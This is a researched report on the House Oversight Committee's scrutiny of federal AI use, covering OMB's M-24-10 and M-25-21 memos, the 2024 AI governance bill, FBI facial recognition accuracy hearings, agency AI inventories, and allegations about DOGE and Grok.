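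Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, agreed with parts of both arguments. He supported the memo but objected to letting everyone opt out of AI and have a human decide instead. He said the Postal Service had used machines to read handwritten zip codes since 1965, and an opt-out would mean hiring thousands of people to read digits. That example was a little unfair, since sorting an envelope hardly affects anyone's rights. He gave a better example when he said that 44 percent of states' food stamp denials are wrong, so a human decision isn't necessarily a safe one. This supports Hammond's point that delay also harms people. It also supports testing, because an agency can't know whether software would do better than its caseworkers until it has measured both.

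The two industry witnesses wanted clearer rules more than weaker ones. Kate Goodloe of BSA, which represents business software companies, said the draft's definitions were so broad that two agencies could classify the same system differently. She wanted agencies to base their precautions on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which many companies already used. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology suppliers, feared that separate procedures at each agency would drive away small companies. He asked OMB to exempt some cybersecurity tools and to let suppliers describe their training data without handing it over. Both groups' members sell to the government, so they had an interest in low compliance costs, but an agency official applying the draft would have faced the same uncertainty.

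Connolly was more interested in who would be in charge. His FITARA law grew out of the discovery that 24 agencies had about 250 people with the title CIO. He asked Ho whether the new AI officers should report to the CIO. Ho said it depended on the CIO's resources, and Connolly told him to think about it when he got back to Stanford.

### The bill that would have made the rules permanent

On March 5, 2024, James Comer introduced the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act. It had cosponsors from both parties, including Mace, Higgins, Connolly and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The committee approved it two days later.

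The main requirement was an "AI governance charter" for every system that was high-risk or that used or produced records about individuals. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024) sets out what an agency would have had to publish before using such a system:

- what the system was for, who built it and who paid for it
- the names and contact details of the officials responsible for its results and its maintenance
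- what kind of data its developers trained and tested it on, or why the agency didn't know
- who had audited it and how often the agency would test it
- whether the agency based decisions on its output, and how people could appeal

GSA would have collected the charters in one searchable public database. Agencies would have had to set up ways to notify people when AI substantially informed a decision about them and, where appropriate, offer a review that didn't depend on the AI. The bill settled Connolly's question by giving CIOs the main responsibility. It also required each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to check compliance every two years, which would have given the committee regular evidence from someone other than the officials it was questioning.

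Agencies could have withheld a charter from the public only to protect classified information, or with OMB's advance approval and notice to Congress. Systems used only for research would have been exempt, and charters for national security systems could have stayed secret.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $6 million through 2029. The estimate was low partly because the office expected the Biden administration's existing orders and memos to satisfy most of the requirements. For the same reason, the bill could have looked unnecessary in 2024, though it would have mattered most after a change of president.

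Comer filed the committee's report on December 18, more than nine months after the vote and about two weeks before that Congress ended. Congress Docket shows no action after the bill went on the House calendar that day.

There is no clear sign that the bill has been revived. The closest successor is the draft "Great American AI Act" of June 2026 from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It calls for accountability in how the government adopts AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But the bill they later introduced covers only the draft's section on audits and transparency reports for large AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

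The committee was much less united about AI outside government. Two weeks after the 36–3 vote, Mace's subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI".

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

OMB issued M-24-10 a week after that hearing. It met the 150-day deadline in Biden's order on the last day, after missing one set by Congress.

The memo's strongest provision told agencies to stop using any AI that affected rights or safety if they hadn't put the required precautions in place by December 1, 2024. One commenter on the draft doubted that OMB had the power to order this. In its published response, OMB (2024) relied on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law that expanded it. The doubt was reasonable, because the 2020 act directs OMB to "inform" agencies' policies, "recommend" approaches and "identify best practices", which sounds more like a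 role giving advice than a power to shut systems down. The committee's bill would have settled the matter by putting OMB in charge of overseeing agencies' AI and making them comply.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told OMB to revise the memo. Its replacement, M-25-21, is dated April 3, 2025. By then agencies had had to follow the old precautions for only four months.

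| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that needs precautions | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact", one category for both |
| Deadline for precautions | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| If an agency doesn't comply | It must stop using the system | It must stop using the system |
| Who can waive a precaution | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency's chief AI officer |
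| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited and certified by the chief AI officer |

Much of Biden's policy survived, even though Republicans had criticized it harshly. Both memos apply when AI is a main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone. They require agencies to test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the staff who run them, keep people in a position to intervene, and offer a way to appeal. The grounds for a waiver hardly changed either. Under both memos, an agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI there, can waive a precaution if it would increase the overall risk or get in the way of critical work.

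OMB removed most of the separate protections for people's rights. Agencies no longer have specific duties to look for and reduce unequal effects on different groups, to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or to offer an opt-out where practicable. The loss of notice may matter most. A veteran can still appeal if an agency rejects a claim partly because of an AI system, but may not know there was a system to challenge. The committee's 2024 bill would have put a notice requirement into law.

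The new deadline also gave agencies another 16 months to put the precautions in place. By then, Hammond's side had largely won the 2023 argument. At a full committee hearing in June 2025, members stressed removing obstacles to AI, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The rules in late 2026

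OMB memo M-25-21 is the main set of rules for agencies' use of AI, and a companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying it. A third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A future OMB director could replace all three without Congress's approval.

The statutes behind them guarantee less, and some of their provisions have expired or will expire. GSA's AI center lost its legal mandate in December 2025. The 2022 law's requirement that agencies keep public inventories of their AI expires in February 2028 and has never applied to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. OMB's duty to keep its guidance up to date lasts until 2036. The committee's 2024 bill would have replaced that duty with a stronger one.

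## How do agencies use AI, and what has the committee found out about it?

Agencies use AI to search photographs for suspects, look for fraud, read medical scans and draft text. The committee has learned the most about facial recognition, partly because GAO had audited the FBI's system before the first hearing. For most other uses, the committee relies on lists that the agencies compile themselves. Since 2025, Democrats have made serious allegations about DOGE and the White House, and court records support only some of them.

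### What an FBI search returns

Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican who then chaired the committee, held its first hearing on facial recognition on March 22, 2017. In an FBI search, an investigator submits a picture, such as a still from an ATM camera. The software scores how closely each stored photo resembles it, using measurements such as the distance between the eyes, and returns the highest-scoring photos in order rather than a name. Police could ask for 2 to 50 candidates, with 20 as the default, according to GAO's *FBI Face Recognition Technology*, the 2016 audit behind the hearing. They always got the number they asked for, even if none of the photos was a close match.

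The FBI told users to treat the candidates only as leads. Benji Hutchinson, who represented the biometrics industry, gave an example of how that should work. A soldier convicted of murder in 1974 had escaped from prison and lived under a false name for more than 37 years. US marshals ran his photograph through Florida's driver's license system, found a match, and confirmed his identity with fingerprints after catching him.

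The FBI's own facial recognition system held over 50 million images, and the bureau could access more than 400 million through the State and Defense departments and 18 states, according to the House Oversight Committee's hearing transcript, *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). Many people appear in more than one of those images. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law estimated that police could search the faces of about half of American adults, including 32 of the committee's 44 members.

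Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI first told Chaffetz that the bureau's database contained only mugshots. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that it also held civil photos, which can come from job applicants' background checks. Del Greco then said the FBI kept those but couldn't search them. She also said the FBI had access to states' driver's license photos but didn't store them. Bedoya reasonably called that a technicality, since drivers whose faces come up in a search are affected the same way wherever their photos are stored. GAO had counted about 36,000 FBI requests that included driver's license databases between August 2011 and December 2015. The FBI had never audited its staff's use of those databases.

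The public had not been in a position to object either. Federal law requires an agency to publish a privacy assessment when it introduces a system like this and again when it changes the system significantly. The FBI published one in 2008, when the project was still being studied, and did not publish the next until September 2015, after more than 20,000 searches in a pilot. When Chaffetz asked why, Del Greco deferred to the Department of Justice, and Chaffetz replied that the FBI is part of that department.

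### The 140 missing suspects

Before putting the system into service, the FBI tested it on 926,000 photos. When the person was in the database, a list of 50 candidates included them 86 percent of the time, just above the 85 percent the FBI required. At that rate, 140 of every 1,000 such searches would return 50 photos of other people and none of the right person.

Real searches probably missed more suspects than the test did. FBI officials acknowledged that shorter lists would probably find fewer suspects, but they hadn't tested any, even though the default length was 20. The working database was also about 30 times the size of the test database, and a bigger database contains more lookalikes.

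More seriously, the test did not measure the false positive rate, which is how often the system wrongly matches someone to a person in the database. The miss rate can't supply that figure because it covers only searches for people whose photos are on file. It also doesn't show how convincing the wrong candidates look or how often investigators pursue one. The FBI had set a 20 percent limit on false positives but decided it was irrelevant to a list of 50 leads, none of which counted as an identification. GAO answered that an accuracy test needs both rates, because a system can find more suspects by returning more photos, but this also produces more false matches. Diana Maurer of GAO told the committee that federal investigators could show up at innocent people's homes or workplaces.

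The FBI also refused to check the accuracy of its partners' systems. According to GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2017), the FBI said that it had no authority to set requirements for them and that it preferred an occasional good lead from a poor system to no lead. Its specialists reviewed the results before agents saw them, which is a fair safeguard against wrong photos. But as GAO noted, a reviewer can't notice a suspect whom the software has left off the list.

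Elijah Cummings, the ranking member, was more worried about race. A 2012 study co-written by FBI experts had found that leading face recognition algorithms were 5 to 10 percent less accurate on African Americans than on white people. Georgetown's researchers had also found that police were disproportionately likely to search for Black people. Cummings called this "a hell of a combination". The FBI saw no need to test for racial bias because its system was "race-blind", but software that never records a person's race can still make more mistakes with some groups' faces.

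### Three more hearings, and no law

Cummings became chairman in 2019 and returned to the subject on May 22. Among the witnesses that day were:

- Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who founded the Algorithmic Justice League
- Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at the University of the District of Columbia
- Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law
- Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
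- Cedric Alexander, a former president of an association of Black police executives

Buolamwini had tested how accurately commercial software guessed a person's gender. She said in the House Oversight Committee's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) that the products' error rates were no more than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men but, in the worst case, more than 30 percent for darker-skinned women. These rates don't apply to the FBI's searches, because finding a person in a database is a different task from guessing gender. But they showed that a company could sell a product without noticing a very large gap in accuracy between groups. Buolamwini asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. Ferguson wanted legislation because courts, deciding one case at a time, would never catch up with the technology.

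Facial recognition alarmed members of both parties. Cummings thought police had probably scanned his face when he walked with protesters in Baltimore after Freddie Gray was fatally injured in police custody in 2015. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the ranking member, feared the government would track people at political rallies. VentureBeat's *Facial recognition moratorium receives bipartisan support in Congress* quotes him as saying "it's time for a timeout". Cummings expected a bill and was considering a full moratorium, according to StateScoop's *Bipartisan consensus in place for facial recognition regulation, lawmakers say*.

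On June 4 the committee questioned the FBI, GAO, the Transportation Security Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests facial recognition software. Del Greco testified that the FBI had tested every list size by the end of 2017, had required users to complete training, and was installing an algorithm that was 99.12 percent accurate. If that rate measures the same thing as the old 86 percent, misses would fall from 140 in 1,000 searches to about 9, but the rate still wouldn't measure false positives. Gretta Goodwin of GAO testified that five of GAO's six recommendations from 2016 remained open, according to the transcript, also titled *Facial Recognition Technology* (House Oversight Committee, 2019).

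Cummings died that October. His successor, Carolyn Maloney of New York, held a third hearing on January 15, 2020, mainly about companies' use of the technology. By then NIST had finished the most thorough test of demographic differences so far. It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Charles Romine of NIST summarized the results in the House Oversight Committee's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020):

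| Task | Where false positives were higher | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one: is this the person they claim to be? | Women, the old and the young, and Asian, African American and Native American people | Some algorithms from Asian developers treated Asian and white faces about equally |
| One-to-many: who in the database is this? | Women and African Americans, most of all African American women | Some of the most accurate algorithms had similar rates for these groups |

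Witnesses drew opposite conclusions about bias in facial recognition. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute at New York University said the worst systems did 100 times worse on Black and Asian faces than on white ones. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said the most accurate algorithms showed little or no bias. Both were right because the algorithms varied so much, so an agency's choice of algorithm matters a great deal. Castro wanted the General Services Administration to set accuracy standards for government purchases.

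The ACLU had found that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, including Jimmy Gomez of California, to people who had been arrested. Mark Meadows of North Carolina thought accuracy was the wrong thing to focus on, because he expected companies to fix such errors within months. He was more afraid that the government would identify Gomez correctly and misuse the result, a risk that grows as the algorithm improves.

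Maloney and Jordan each promised a bill at the hearing, but neither became law. The National Interest's *Tech Companies Build Big Brother Surveillance While Congress Paralyzed By Impeachment* quotes Meadows as saying that Cummings's death had put the work on hold, and names President Trump's first impeachment as another obstacle. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez blamed technology companies' lobbying of both parties, according to IAPP's *Bipartisan lawmakers look to ban facial recognition in absence of rules*.

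Members had also agreed that facial recognition was dangerous, but not on what to do about it. In the summer of 2019, the committee discussed ending funding for new federal uses, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. House Committee in talks to restrict federal funding for facial biometrics*. A bill from eight Democrats would have required a court order for each federal use, but it died in the committee, according to LegiScan's *FACE Protection Act of 2019* (2019). A 2021 bill proposed a moratorium until Congress specifically allowed the technology. The Security Industry Association, which had testified in 2020, immediately opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facial recognition technology comes under congressional scrutiny*. Jordan mainly wanted to restrain the government, and he said at the January 2020 hearing that he didn't intend to hold back private companies' technology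 unnecessarily.

In June 2021, GAO found that more than a dozen agencies didn't know which facial recognition systems their staff used for law enforcement, and that August it reported that 10 of 24 agencies planned to expand their use of facial recognition, according to CDT's *Recognizing the Threats* (2021). In September 2023, GAO reported that only 10 of 196 FBI staff with access to an outside facial recognition service had completed training in it.

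Congress still has not passed a law specifically on agencies' use of facial recognition. OMB's memo M-25-21 presumes that identifying people by their faces in public places is high-impact, so an agency must take the memo's precautions or get a waiver. Accuracy has improved greatly. In NIST's 2018 test, the best software failed to find the match in about 0.2 percent of mugshot searches. The mugshots were mostly clear and front-facing, and a blurred image from a street camera is much harder to match.

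### What the inventories count

Most agencies must publish an AI use-case inventory every year. Each entry describes a system's purpose and stage of development, and newer inventories also indicate whether the use is high-impact. The inventories can include details that agencies haven't announced. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory listed NEC as the supplier of Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers had been using for months to identify people by their faces. Hutchinson worked for NEC when he testified in 2017.

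Besides military and intelligence systems, the inventories leave out some sensitive uses at other agencies. They also don't show how heavily an agency uses a system. A chatbot open to 50,000 employees and a trial involving ten people can each take up one line. The inventories generally don't give error rates either, so nobody could have learned from one what GAO learned about the FBI's 86 percent figure.

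GAO audited the early inventories in December 2023. Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five gave complete information on every use. Some entries turned out not to be AI. The government's combined public list had about 700 entries for 2023 and 2,133 for 2024, after late additions.

Agencies had left out AI systems they already used, and adding one raises the count without any new AI. In 2023, for example, Nancy Mace found that a DHS facial recognition program was missing. If the department had added it the following year, the addition would have looked like growth. OMB also issued new reporting instructions for 2024. The higher count therefore doesn't show that federal AI use tripled in a year.

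Some of the growth was real, though. In July 2025 GAO reported that the inventories of 11 agencies had grown from 571 AI uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, went from 32 uses to 282, accounting for about 46 percent of the total increase. Better record-keeping is less likely to explain the rise in generative AI, because few agencies could have had many such systems to overlook before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

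### Joining up the data

Mace chaired a full committee hearing on federal AI on June 5, 2025. She said that agencies were using AI to spot patterns of fraud before making payments, and that AI agents were beginning to take over paperwork. Old computer systems, slow procurement and poorly managed data were hindering adoption, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two of the four majority witnesses, Bhavin Shah of Moveworks and Linda Miller of TrackLight, had founded companies that sell AI for office work and fraud detection.

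GAO estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, so the possible savings are large. The estimate doesn't measure how much of those losses AI could prevent.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard and the minority witness, warned about DOGE taking data out of agencies and feeding it into AI systems. His warning conflicts with Mace's objection to "information silos". An agency can catch more fraud if it can compare its records with another's, but separate databases limit how much a hacker can steal or an official can look up. Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, then acting as the senior Democrat, feared that the administration would combine Americans' data in one database and use it for surveillance.

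Lynch made several allegations about DOGE, most of them based on press reports or whistleblowers. He said its staff had reportedly put sensitive personal information into unvetted AI software. They had also reportedly used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to analyze government data, and had introduced it at the Department of Homeland Security without approval. He argued that Musk could use federal data to improve his own AI and learn his competitors' secrets.

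Gerald Connolly had written to 24 agencies in March 2025 to ask what AI DOGE was using and on what data. At the hearing, Lynch moved to subpoena Musk, and Clay Higgins of Louisiana moved to set the motion aside. Mace declared after a voice vote that Higgins had won, but Democrats demanded a recorded vote, and she suspended the hearing while the clerk prepared for it. Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, suggested that Republicans needed the time to find their absent members. The motion to subpoena Musk failed.

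After Reuters reported on Grok in May 2025, a Homeland Security spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular tool. That denial leaves open whether DOGE's own staff had used Grok and what information they had entered into it.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to a court, disclosing that DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration had shared data through an outside server the agency hadn't approved. The agency couldn't determine what they had put on it. This supports Schneier's concern about security, but it doesn't show that anyone fed the data to an AI system. Records from a separate lawsuit over canceled humanities grants showed that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether projects were related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The staff were using AI in a government decision, but on grant descriptions rather than people's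 private records. Neither case supports the allegation that Musk's company gained an advantage from federal data.

Democrats repeatedly asked about Grok, xAI's chatbot. FedScoop reported that Robert Garcia, the new ranking member, and others wrote to the General Services Administration about its work with Grok. By then, xAI had announced a $200 million Defense Department contract, and Grok had recently produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts.

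### The president's chatbot

On October 29, 2026, Garcia and Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the ranking member of the Judiciary Committee, sent a letter to President Trump. They relied on press reports that Trump had spent hours talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He had reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

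The letter also mentioned a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Raskin and Garcia presented both as examples of AI misuse. But they wrote of the deaths that "if" the military had acted on a chatbot's faulty advice, Americans had a right to know. The letter is evidence of what they suspected and wanted to find out, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot chose the target.

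They asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. The briefing was to cover how the White House keeps records of chatbot prompts and responses, its contracts with AI suppliers, how it protects the data and who can see it, and any past incidents of concern.

They argued that the president's conversations with a chatbot about his official duties belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. In separate guidance for agencies, the National Archives tells them to keep AI results that they rely on for a decision, but largely leaves them to judge which results those are. The White House may not accept that it has any duty to keep such records. In April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 act is unconstitutional, according to the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force. Raskin and Garcia helped lead a brief defending the act in a lawsuit brought by historians.
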